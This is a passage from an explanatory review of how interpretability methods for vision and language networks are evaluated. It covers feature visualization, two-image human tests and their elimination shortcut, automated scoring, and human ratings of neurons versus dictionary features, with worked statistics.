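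For each layer, they ranked all the activations that one image produces, did the same for another image, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They then put the result on a scale. On this scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat and an airplane at 0.3, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization at 0.32, the visualization scores (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

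Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored around zero, meaning that a picture made for the cat class produced activations no more like those of cat photographs than photographs of airplanes or pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualizations' unusual style alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores. When the researchers took their baselines from two other collections of photographs, one of which shared no classes with the training data, photographs of the same class still resembled one another much more than the visualizations resembled photographs.

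Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence covers only ten classes and the last layer of one network. The similarity rises in the layers closest to the units they visualized. A visualization could differ from photographs in the early layers because it shows the right object in unnatural colours and textures. But Olah and colleagues describe the middle layers as responding to textures and parts of objects, and a good visualization of a cat should share some of these with a real cat.

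A picture that passes the check could still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs of cows all include grass. A visualization of realistic cows on grass would pass, and most viewers would conclude that the unit responds to cows. Top-activating images pass automatically because they are real photographs, but they can mislead in the same way, as the questions about songs did for neuron 221 in BERT.

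### Why people can still score above chance

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can't guarantee correct predictions unless one already knows a great deal about the unit. Perfect visualizations can show the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, but these two extremes put almost no constraint on its response to other images. For example, three hypothetical units that respond only to an image's brightness could have the same highest and lowest points but respond differently to the brightness levels in between.

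| Brightness | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 1 (white) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three have the same visualizations, a white image for the maximum and a black one for the minimum, so a viewer can't tell from them whether a mid-gray image gives a value near the maximum, as for Q, or near the minimum, as for P. The theorem covers neural networks in general. For any method of predicting a unit's response from the two pictures, there is a unit with the same pictures whose response to some image differs from the prediction by at least half the distance between its minimum and maximum. Always predicting the midpoint is never off by more than that, so for such units the pictures give no guaranteed improvement over knowing the range.

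This seems to contradict the 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues measured. Geirhos and colleagues answer that a person's way of reading pictures can happen to suit a particular unit. Most people who saw a white image and a black one would guess that brighter images activate the unit more. Asked whether brightness 0.1 or 0.9 activates it more, they would be right about P and Q but wrong about R. The theorem shows only that units like R are possible and that a viewer can't tell from the pictures which kind of unit they are looking at. The human test was also easier than the task in the theorem, because it always used one photograph from each extreme of the unit's range.

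The theorem rules out a guarantee for all possible units, while the experiments estimate how often people guess correctly about the units that training produces. Above-chance scores suggest that units like R are in the minority in Inception V1, at least at the extremes of their range. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training or ordinary photographs make well-behaved units more likely. Until researchers settle that, good scores on one network are weak grounds for trusting visualizations of another, and they have to test each kind of network separately.

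They made a first attempt to identify the well-behaved units in advance. Based on their theory, they expected units with simpler, more linear responses to be easier to interpret. To measure linearity, they started the optimization from a strongly activating photograph and recorded how sharply its direction turned from one step to the next. They compared this with human scores for 84 units from a later study that ran the two-image test on nine image networks. Units with straighter paths tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and score), but only over the first few steps. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

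Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as top-activating photographs. That other evidence can be manipulated too. They cite a 2024 study that changed visualizations by training the network further, without a special circuit, and another that replaced a unit's top-activating photographs while leaving its visualization unchanged. Researchers still use the two-image test, including beyond the pictures it was designed for, and a 2026 control examined how people score on it when the informative images are missing.

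## Test scores with the informative images removed

Someone who guesses in a two-image test is right half the time, so researchers have read scores above 50 per cent as evidence that participants learned something from a unit's top-activating images. That inference holds only if those images are the only useful information on the screen. The test also shows images that activate the unit very weakly, and participants can learn from those too.

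### Nine networks with similar scores

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test to find out whether bigger and newer image networks are easier to interpret. They had two reasons to expect an improvement. A larger network has more units, so it has less need to make one unit respond to several things. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same features.

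The researchers compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk, and 76,000 of those responses passed their checks for attention and effort.

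With photographs as reference images, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers could make them. The researchers designed the study to detect gaps of about 10 percentage points, so smaller differences may exist.

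The researchers also made the test harder for two of the networks. In the standard version, the strongly activating photograph ranked between 181st and 200th among the 1.28 million in the training set. In the first harder version it came from the 99th percentile, so about 12,800 photographs activated the unit more. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. The 80 per cent figure therefore measures how well people tell the extremes apart, and gives little information about the rest of a unit's range.

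### Replacing the top-activating images

Zimmermann and colleagues expected a score of 50 per cent for a network that people couldn't understand at all. Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver tested this assumption on two of the nine networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced each unit's top-activating images with photographs that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about what the unit responds to. They left the least-activating images on the screen.

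| Network | Participants | Trials | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

Participants beat chance on both networks, which Colin and colleagues attribute to a process of elimination. In one of their example trials from the original test, the least-activating images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn. A participant can therefore reject the photograph that resembles those images and choose the other, even though it is hard to say what the unit does detect.

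The least-activating images often resemble one another for the same reason that the top images of a random direction do. The images with the lowest values along a direction have the highest values along the opposite direction, which may also point toward a cluster of similar images. In the hypothetical layer with dogs, flowers and cars, the ten lowest images on the direction (0.8, 0.6) are all cars. A participant who sees nine cars labelled as weakly activating and then has to choose between a dog and a car will choose the dog.

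If participants guess whenever elimination fails, an accuracy of 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 means that elimination worked on about 20 per cent of trials. For ViT-B/32, it worked on about 7 per cent. The ViT-B/32 result is less certain. The intervals are calculated as if every trial were independent, but each person answered 40 of them, and people differ. If this trebled the variance, the interval for ViT-B/32 would widen to about 4 points either side and include 50 per cent. The interval for ResNet-50 would still be well above 50 per cent.

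Participants in the control beat chance over thousands of trials, so they must have used real information, most likely from the least-activating images. Apophenia doesn't raise scores in a prediction test, so the control doesn't measure it. The two new photographs could also have helped participants, for example if one looked more striking, but they probably contributed little, since Borowski and colleagues' participants were close to chance when they saw no reference images.

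The control therefore exposes a flaw in the test. It can't show how often participants believed they saw a pattern, because they had to choose one of the two photographs even if they saw no pattern.

### Comparing networks with different baselines

In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, so ResNet-50 looked slightly more interpretable. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses when each network's score is compared with its own baseline. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline (83 − 60.0), and ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above (80 − 53.6; they give 27).

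Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. A network with a baseline of 60 has only 40 points left to gain, while one with a baseline of 53.6 has 46.4. Suppose that elimination solves a fixed share of trials, whether or not the participant understands the top-activating images. The share of the remaining trials that participants solve by understanding is then the gain divided by the room for gain:

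$$\frac{83 - 60.0}{100 - 60.0} = 0.575 \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} = 0.569$$

On this calculation the two networks are practically tied. The reversed gap of 3.4 points also has a margin of error of about 4 points, assuming the ViT-B/32 score is as uncertain as the ResNet-50 score. The control therefore gives good reason to disregard the raw lead of 3 points, but it is only weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network.

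Scores also change between studies. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, repeated the test on almost the same ResNet-50 units, with participants recruited through a different site, Prolific. They measured 78.8 per cent, compared with 83.0 in the 2023 study. This difference is larger than the gap between the two networks.

That study had already tried to remove the shortcut. For each unit, the researchers looked up the category labels of the top-activating reference images and searched the 400 least-activating photographs for nine with the same labels, moving to broader categories when they found no match. If both sets show monkeys, participants can't find the answer just by ruling out monkeys. Accuracy for units was 76.2 per cent with matched categories, 2.6 points lower than without matching. If elimination solves a fixed 20 per cent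 of trials, removing it completely should lower an 83 per cent score by about 4 points. The matching may therefore have removed much of the problem, but the researchers inspected the trials and judged it only partly successful.

### A computed score in place of participants

The 2023 study cost around 12,000 dollars and covered only a small fraction of the units in nine networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity that its developers had tuned to match human judgements. Klindt and colleagues had scored directions by visual similarity in 2023, but the 2024 method uses it to answer the two-image test.

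For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates the average similarity to the top-activating reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the least-activating ones. Call the results $\Delta_+$ for the photograph that really does activate the unit strongly and $\Delta_-$ for the other. The probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

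with $\alpha = 0.16$, which the researchers chose to match human scores on 5 per cent of the units. (They print $\alpha$ as a multiplier, but then no score could exceed about 0.66, and they report scores of 0.99.) The final score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The least-activating images appear in both differences, so the program can use elimination as well. The following example uses invented similarities.

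| Reference images | Strongly activating photograph: similarity to top set / bottom set | Weakly activating photograph: similarity to top set / bottom set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating and least-activating | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Middle-ranked and least-activating | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.65 |

In the second row, the middle-ranked images resemble both photographs equally, so they don't affect the choice between them. The score is still well above 0.5 because one photograph looks more like the least-activating images.

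The computed scores closely match human ones, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. Random variation in the human scores would limit even an ideal measure to about 0.82 across units. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions on units that nobody had judged. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest computed scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 new participants took the test. People did best on the first group and worst on the second, with randomly chosen units in between.

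The program predicts how people do on the test, including whatever part of their performance comes from elimination. The 42 hardest units in ResNet-50 had an average computed score of 0.59, and people scored close to that. The 2026 participants scored about the same on this network without any informative images, so people may have learned almost nothing about these 42 units.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the computed score to rank 835 networks and more than 70 million units. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet came first, and networks that classify photographs more accurately tended to score lower. But the baselines for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differ by more than 6 points, over half the width of this range, so some of the ranking could reflect how easy it is to answer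 by elimination in each network. Rerunning the program with middle-ranked images would test this without human participants.

The same researchers also scored a ResNet-50 during training. Its score was already above chance before training, when its units depended heavily on colour. The score rose to around 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined for the rest of training. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors that people recognize easily and later replaces them with more complex ones.

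Other automated measures score a unit's images without setting a test. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes computed measures of how clear a common theme is and how many distinct themes the examples contain, and compares them with user studies. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of four synthetic images for 100 randomly chosen dictionary features, without knowing which method had made them. The people and the models all gave the same method the highest scores. Their agreement is evidence about which pictures look clearest, but a clear picture may not show what activates the feature.

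### Clicking on the feature

Colin and colleagues designed two new tests that use neither least-activating images nor a choice between two photographs, and used them to compare dictionary features from six vision transformers. To keep the task similar across networks, they took 559 photographs and, for each one, selected the three features that mattered most to each network's classification.

For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, the nine photographs that activated the feature most, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the first test, participants clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. The researchers call the result localizability.

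A click's score depends on the heatmap for the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than at the clicked pixel, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These calculations use a simplified but equivalent form of the paper's formula. Suppose a feature responds to a dog's ear, and 20 per cent of the pixels are above the mean, so $p_\mu$ is 0.8. A click on a pixel at $p = 0.95$ scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875. A click on a pixel at $p = 0.6$ scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. A click at the mean always scores 0.5, which the researchers call chance.

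However, random clicks would average 0.35 for this feature, not 0.5. They would land below the mean 80 per cent of the time, with an average score of 0.25, and above it 20 per cent of the time, with an average of 0.75. For a feature with half its pixels above the mean, random clicks would average 0.5. The scoring therefore puts features that are active in a small area at a disadvantage. The networks with the most concentrated features still did best, so this can't explain their advantage.

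People don't click at random, though, and they may beat chance just by attending to the main object, as in the occlusion test. Colin and colleagues report no group that clicked without seeing the explanations, so how much this habit adds to each score is unknown.

### Describing the feature

In the second test, participants saw the same explanations, wrote one sentence about what the feature represents, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Nobody has a correct description to compare these sentences with, so the researchers computed two substitutes.

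The first, plausibility, uses CLIP, which can measure how well a text matches an image. The researchers cropped the most active area from each of the nine photographs and averaged the crops' similarity to the participant's sentence. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and sentences paired with images for a different feature averaged 0.19. The second, agreement, uses a language model to measure how similar different people's sentences about the same feature are.

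Plausibility and agreement can both be high when a description is wrong about the feature. Plausibility measures whether the description fits the images shown, and agreement measures whether people interpret those images in the same way. A participant who described neuron 221 in BERT as "song titles" would have given a plausible description of the Quora questions, and other people reading those questions would have agreed.

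| Network | Training | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
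| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B's lead over the four foundation models appears in all three measures of interpretability. The test that asks people to click and the one that asks them to write also ranked the networks similarly. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, again found foundation models less interpretable with the clicking test, but this is the same group using its own method.

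The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 (72.4) shrank from more than 6 points to 1.4. DINOv3 and CLIP (72.2) moved ahead of ViT-S (69.2), and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place.

Using CLIP to score descriptions of its own features could also favour CLIP, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with text. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP stayed last. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring models could still share biases about what counts as a good description.

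With only six networks, it's also hard to say what makes features interpretable. The paper's main text reports 27 correlations between an interpretability measure and some other property of the networks, and one or two of these would be expected to fall below the 0.05 level by chance alone. Six did. Three involved how concentrated the features were, and three involved how closely a network's broad grouping of similar things matches people's. If the second relationship is real, the tests partly measure whether a network groups things as its viewers do.

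### Confidence without accuracy

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, with an average of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 had the lowest agreement, the lowest localizability (71, against 86 for ViT-B) and the second-lowest plausibility. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can feel more interpretable than it is, and they note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

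The confidence ratings come from the people who wrote descriptions, while localizability comes from the clicking test, so it is fairer to compare confidence with agreement and plausibility. That comparison supports the same conclusion. But DINOv2's average confidence is only 0.07 higher than ViT-B's on a five-point scale, and all six averages lie within 0.3 of one another. The stronger evidence is that people were about equally confident about every network, although they agreed with one another much less about some than about others.

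Colin and colleagues report correlations of 0.34 between confidence and plausibility and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. These seem to be calculated across individual features, since correlating the six rows in the table gives 0.26 and −0.20. A participant's confidence is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular description is good, and almost no evidence of which network is easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar limit in 2023. Confident answers were more often correct for nearly all the networks when the reference images were photographs, but for two networks at most when the images were synthetic.

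A confident description that fits the images poorly is the closest thing to apophenia in these experiments, but it isn't quite the same. The nine photographs for a feature usually have something in common, and a participant may have named the wrong thing. To measure apophenia, the researchers would have needed to ask people to describe sets of randomly chosen photographs as well. Their baseline of 0.19 measures how a mismatched sentence scores, but not how confident someone would be after describing a feature that doesn't exist.

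## Human ratings of neurons and dictionary features

Several studies have asked people whether they understand dictionary features better than single neurons. Bricken and colleagues did this for a small language model in the 2023 study that produced their features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did it for the language model Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Colin and colleagues (2024) did it for two image networks. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder and did not include neurons.

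| Study | Raters | Items | Blinding | Scale | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One of the researchers | 162 neurons and features | Yes | 0 to 14 | Random inputs, random directions |
| Marks and colleagues | Machine learning researchers, number not reported | Neurons and features | Not reported | 0 to 100 | All three |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 5 for one model, 7 for the other | 342 features | Yes, with one exception | No, Maybe, Yes | All three |
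| Colin and colleagues | 392 people recruited online | 80 neurons and 80 directions per network | Each person saw only one kind | Share of correct choices | All three |

Only Bricken and colleagues rated items from a network without learned structure, which was a copy of their model with shuffled weights. They used no random text and no random directions. The four studies can therefore show whether people rate one kind of item above another, but they give little idea of how people would rate a meaningless item.

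### How much higher the features scored

Bricken and colleagues' rater was Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, who didn't know whether he was looking at a neuron or a feature. For each item he read passages in which it was active, along with a list of the tokens it makes the model more likely to predict next. (A token is a word or word fragment that a language model reads as one piece.) He formed an interpretation and then gave points:

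- up to 3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the most strongly activating tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well the predicted tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was

If some predicted tokens didn't fit, the rater could still add a point when their effects were clearly separate in size from those of the tokens that did fit. The maximum score is 14 because an item with full marks for predicted tokens can't earn this extra point.

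The researchers didn't want the scores to depend on the strongest examples alone, so they divided each item's activations into 11 equal ranges between zero and the maximum. Jermyn scored 412 of these ranges separately, or about 2.5 per item. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any interpretation. The median range for features scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

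Jermyn found no interpretation for at least half of the neurons, which suggests that he did not see patterns in everything. But he was a single rater with a stake in the method, and the blinding may not have hidden which units were features. Dictionary features usually activate on far fewer tokens than neurons do, which someone familiar with them could recognize. He had also already used the predicted tokens to form his interpretation, so the points for them are not an independent check. The researchers left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they activated on less than one in a million examples or on none, so the scores describe only the other 89 per cent.

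Marks and colleagues used a similar display. Raters saw the tokens that activated an item most, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off, and passages with its activations shaded in blue. The raters then described the item and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Marks and colleagues call them crowdworkers but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They acknowledge that this choice influenced the results.

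| Items | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 most important for matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 most important for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Importance here is an estimate of how much the model's output changes when the researchers alter a neuron or feature. Choosing important neurons barely changed the ratings, but choosing important features raised them a lot. This may be partly because the biography task relies on easily recognized features, many of which simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

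The score for neurons is a low baseline. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate axis of the activation spaces they studied, including those of the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect the axes to be meaningful. This makes their neurons a partial substitute for the missing random directions. The neurons may be rated higher than random directions would be, because the 2023 LessWrong test on this model found that residual stream axes scored higher than random directions on an automated measure. It's still unclear whether the neurons' score of 32.6 reflects slight interpretability or is what these raters would give to randomly chosen passages.

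### Neurons and directions in image networks

Colin and colleagues used the two-image test, in which an imagined pattern gives no advantage, instead of asking for ratings. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the study successfully. Each participant did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary directions.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
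| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

Each percentage is uncertain by about 1.5 points. The directions did significantly better in all three experiments, and their advantage came mostly from deeper layers. Scores for directions rose with depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while the correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

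The directions came from a method called CRAFT. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They approximated these activations as weighted sums of ten directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or weights. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images, then ranked images by their activation along it.

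The researchers selected images slightly differently for the two conditions. For each neuron, they set aside 2,900 of 50,000 images, the 2,500 that activated it most and the 400 that activated it least. They ranked this same pool for the dictionary direction, so the images that represent a direction were filtered by the neuron's activation before being filtered by the direction's. The images that represent a neuron were filtered only by the neuron's activation.

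A second filter could help even if its direction were arbitrary. Suppose a neuron's top images are a mixture of cats and cars, each in a tight cluster. Ranking them by a random direction would probably select nine pictures of one kind, as in the layer with dogs, flowers and cars, and participants would do better with those pictures than with the neuron's. To find out how much of the 8.9 points is due to CRAFT, researchers would have to rank the same pool by random directions.

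Colin and colleagues checked whether their directions matter to the network by estimating how much each one affects the score for the predicted class. The directions did not differ significantly from neurons in ResNet50 and had a slight advantage in VGG16. This makes it less likely that the directions only sort pictures in a pleasing way, but the researchers didn't make the same estimate for random directions.

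The choice between neurons and directions also changes how the networks compare. With neurons, VGG16 and ResNet50 are practically tied, at 77.1 and 76.2 per cent. With dictionary directions, ResNet50 leads by 3.6 points (p = 0.016). Colin and colleagues think ResNet50 has more superposition, so that judging its neurons one at a time hides more of what the network represents. They support this with a measure of how closely a direction $\mathbf{d}$ follows a single neuron's axis:

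$$H(\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1 / \lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the number of neurons, $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights (none is negative), and $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2$ is the arrow's length. The score is 1 for an arrow along one axis and 0 for an arrow that weights all neurons equally. The cat's arrow in the three-unit layer, (0.6, 0.8, 0), has weights that sum to 1.4 and a length of 1, so it scores (1.73 − 1.4)/(1.73 − 1), or about 0.45. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a small but statistically clear difference. This difference could plausibly explain the reversal, but two networks are too few to show that it does.

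### When a shared tendency to see patterns cancels

There is good reason to trust comparisons like these even without a measured false-positive rate. Raters who see patterns in anything will see them in both neurons and features, so the tendency should cancel when researchers compare the two. On a numerical scale, it can cancel exactly. If Marks and colleagues' raters scored every item 20 points too high, the difference between random neurons and random features would still be 20.2 points.

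An ordinary sparse autoencoder underestimates feature activations because it is trained with a penalty on their size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues developed a gated version that separates the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of how active it is, and applies the penalty only to the decision. They wanted to know whether this improvement made the features harder to interpret.

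Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features appeared in random order, with no indication of which autoencoder, layer or part of the model they came from. However, because of a software problem, raters judged Gemma's attention features separately and so knew they came from attention. For each feature, a rater wrote down an explanation and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether it fit the feature's behaviour, particularly on its highest-activating examples.

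The researchers then paired each gated feature with an ordinary one from the same layer and part of the same model, judged by the same person. A rater who answers Yes to everything produces only ties, which favour neither method. With No counted as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). The evidence was weaker still for each of the two models separately (p = 0.15 and p = 0.13). Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least comparable to ordinary ones, but that they can't definitively call gated features more interpretable.

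Pairing stops lenient raters from favouring one method, but their leniency still affects the size of the difference. Let $t$ be the share of items with a real pattern, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of items that raters call meaningful is $th + (1-t)f$. If $h$ and $f$ are the same for neurons (N) and features (F), the difference between the two shares is

$$(t_F - t_N)(h - f)$$

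If raters say yes to 90 per cent of real patterns and 30 per cent of empty material, a real difference of 20 points between two kinds of item shrinks to 12 points in their ratings. The better kind still comes out ahead as long as raters say yes more often to real patterns than to empty material. But the smaller difference is harder to detect, so the absence of a clear winner in the study of gated autoencoders is weaker evidence of equality than it would be with stricter raters. That study also included no empty material, so there was no way to measure how lenient its raters were.

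The argument works only if both displays invite false positives equally. The invented cases below all use a hit rate of 90 per cent.

| Case | Items with a real pattern (neurons / features) | False-positive rate (neurons / features) | Items that raters call meaningful (neurons / features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal invitation | 20% / 60% | 30% / 30% | 42% / 66% |
| Features invite more, no real difference | 40% / 40% | 20% / 50% | 48% / 66% |
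| Features invite more, neurons really better | 50% / 40% | 20% / 50% | 55% / 66% |

The features score 66 per cent and come out ahead in every row. In the second row the display accounts for the whole 18-point difference, and in the third it reverses the true order. A researcher who saw only the last column couldn't tell the three cases apart.

Dictionary features may invite more false positives than neurons do. In a typical passage, a feature highlights one or two tokens, while a neuron may highlight many. A rater who has to explain ten isolated words can often find something they share, such as being nouns or coming after a comma. It is harder to find a theme that accounts for dozens of words highlighted at different strengths. Results from the 2026 clicking test are consistent with this, since people did best with features that were active in a small area of the image, though those features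 may actually be simpler.

Researchers could measure this by making decoys in both formats. One set would highlight random tokens as sparsely as a feature does, and the other as densely as a neuron does. If raters called both sets meaningful equally often, the comparison between neurons and features would be fair in that respect. None of the four studies used such decoys.

False positives could explain Bricken and colleagues' result only if they were far more common for features than for neurons. If neither had any real pattern, Jermyn would have had to give at least half of the feature displays 12 or more points out of 14 while finding no interpretation for at least half of the neuron displays. The features were therefore very likely more consistent than the neurons. Some of that consistency could still have come from the text rather than from what the model had learned, which a comparison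 with random baselines could test.

In Colin and colleagues' study, a shared advantage may have shrunk the difference between neurons and directions. Elimination could help participants with either kind of item in the original test. When the researchers made elimination harder by matching categories, the difference grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. Elimination can't easily account for the whole change, because if it solved a fixed 20 per cent of the original trials, it would have reduced a difference of 8.9 points only to about 7.1. Chance probably contributed, since different people took the two versions and the change of 4.2 points has a margin of error of about 3.

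### Checking judgements by switching features off

Marks and colleagues also tested human judgements without relying on ratings. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this training set, and the classifier learned to rely on it. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

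The researchers identified 67 features that affected the classifier's answers and inspected each one in a display similar to the one the raters used. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, while the rate at which its answers matched gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

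They compared this with a method that replaces human judgement with the gender labels, which the researchers had not used. It switches off the 55 features that contribute most to predicting gender. The results were almost identical, at 88.5 per cent for profession and 54.3 per cent for gender. If the researchers had only imagined what the features meant, they would probably have switched off many of the wrong ones.

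This experiment shows that people can interpret some dictionary features correctly, but gender may be an unusually easy case, because pronouns and first names are simple to recognize. The paper reports no run with 55 randomly chosen features switched off, so it is unclear how much the human choices contributed. The researchers gave up on the same procedure with neurons because essentially none were interpretable. When they switched off the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, again chosen with the labels, the classifier's answers matched gender 73.2 per cent of the time.

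### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Raters can give the wrong description of a feature that has a real pattern. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and paid little attention to grammatical properties such as plural nouns. Passages about politics often contain plural nouns, such as "voters" and "senators", so both labels could fit the same examples. This habit is a particular problem for the features that match verbs to subjects, many of which detect whether a noun is singular or plural. Marks and colleagues suggest trying different instructions to correct it.

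A similar error appears in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), although a language model, o4-mini, wrote the labels there. One publicly available dictionary feature, from layer 29 of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, was labelled "references to coffee". It activated on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff" whatever the word means.

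Ronge and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. They gave it the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model continued with text about a coffin, but when they strongly suppressed the "coffee" feature, it wrote "casket" instead. A feature that represented the drink should have had no effect on a sentence about a funeral.

Ronge and colleagues found the same kind of error in other features. A feature with a label about Morocco also activated on other words containing "mor". Another, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", activated just as readily on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. They point out that such failures could come from the feature, the automatic label or the intervention. For the coffee feature, the activations and the intervention agree, so the label is most likely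 wrong.

A human labeller could easily have made the same mistake. Suppose that "coffee" is 50 times as common as "coffin" in the text that researchers search for examples. Ten random examples of the feature would then have an 82 per cent chance of not including "coffin" (50/51 to the tenth power). If "coffee" also activates the feature more strongly, the top examples would contain only "coffee". Every rater would see ten sentences about coffee and agree on the label.

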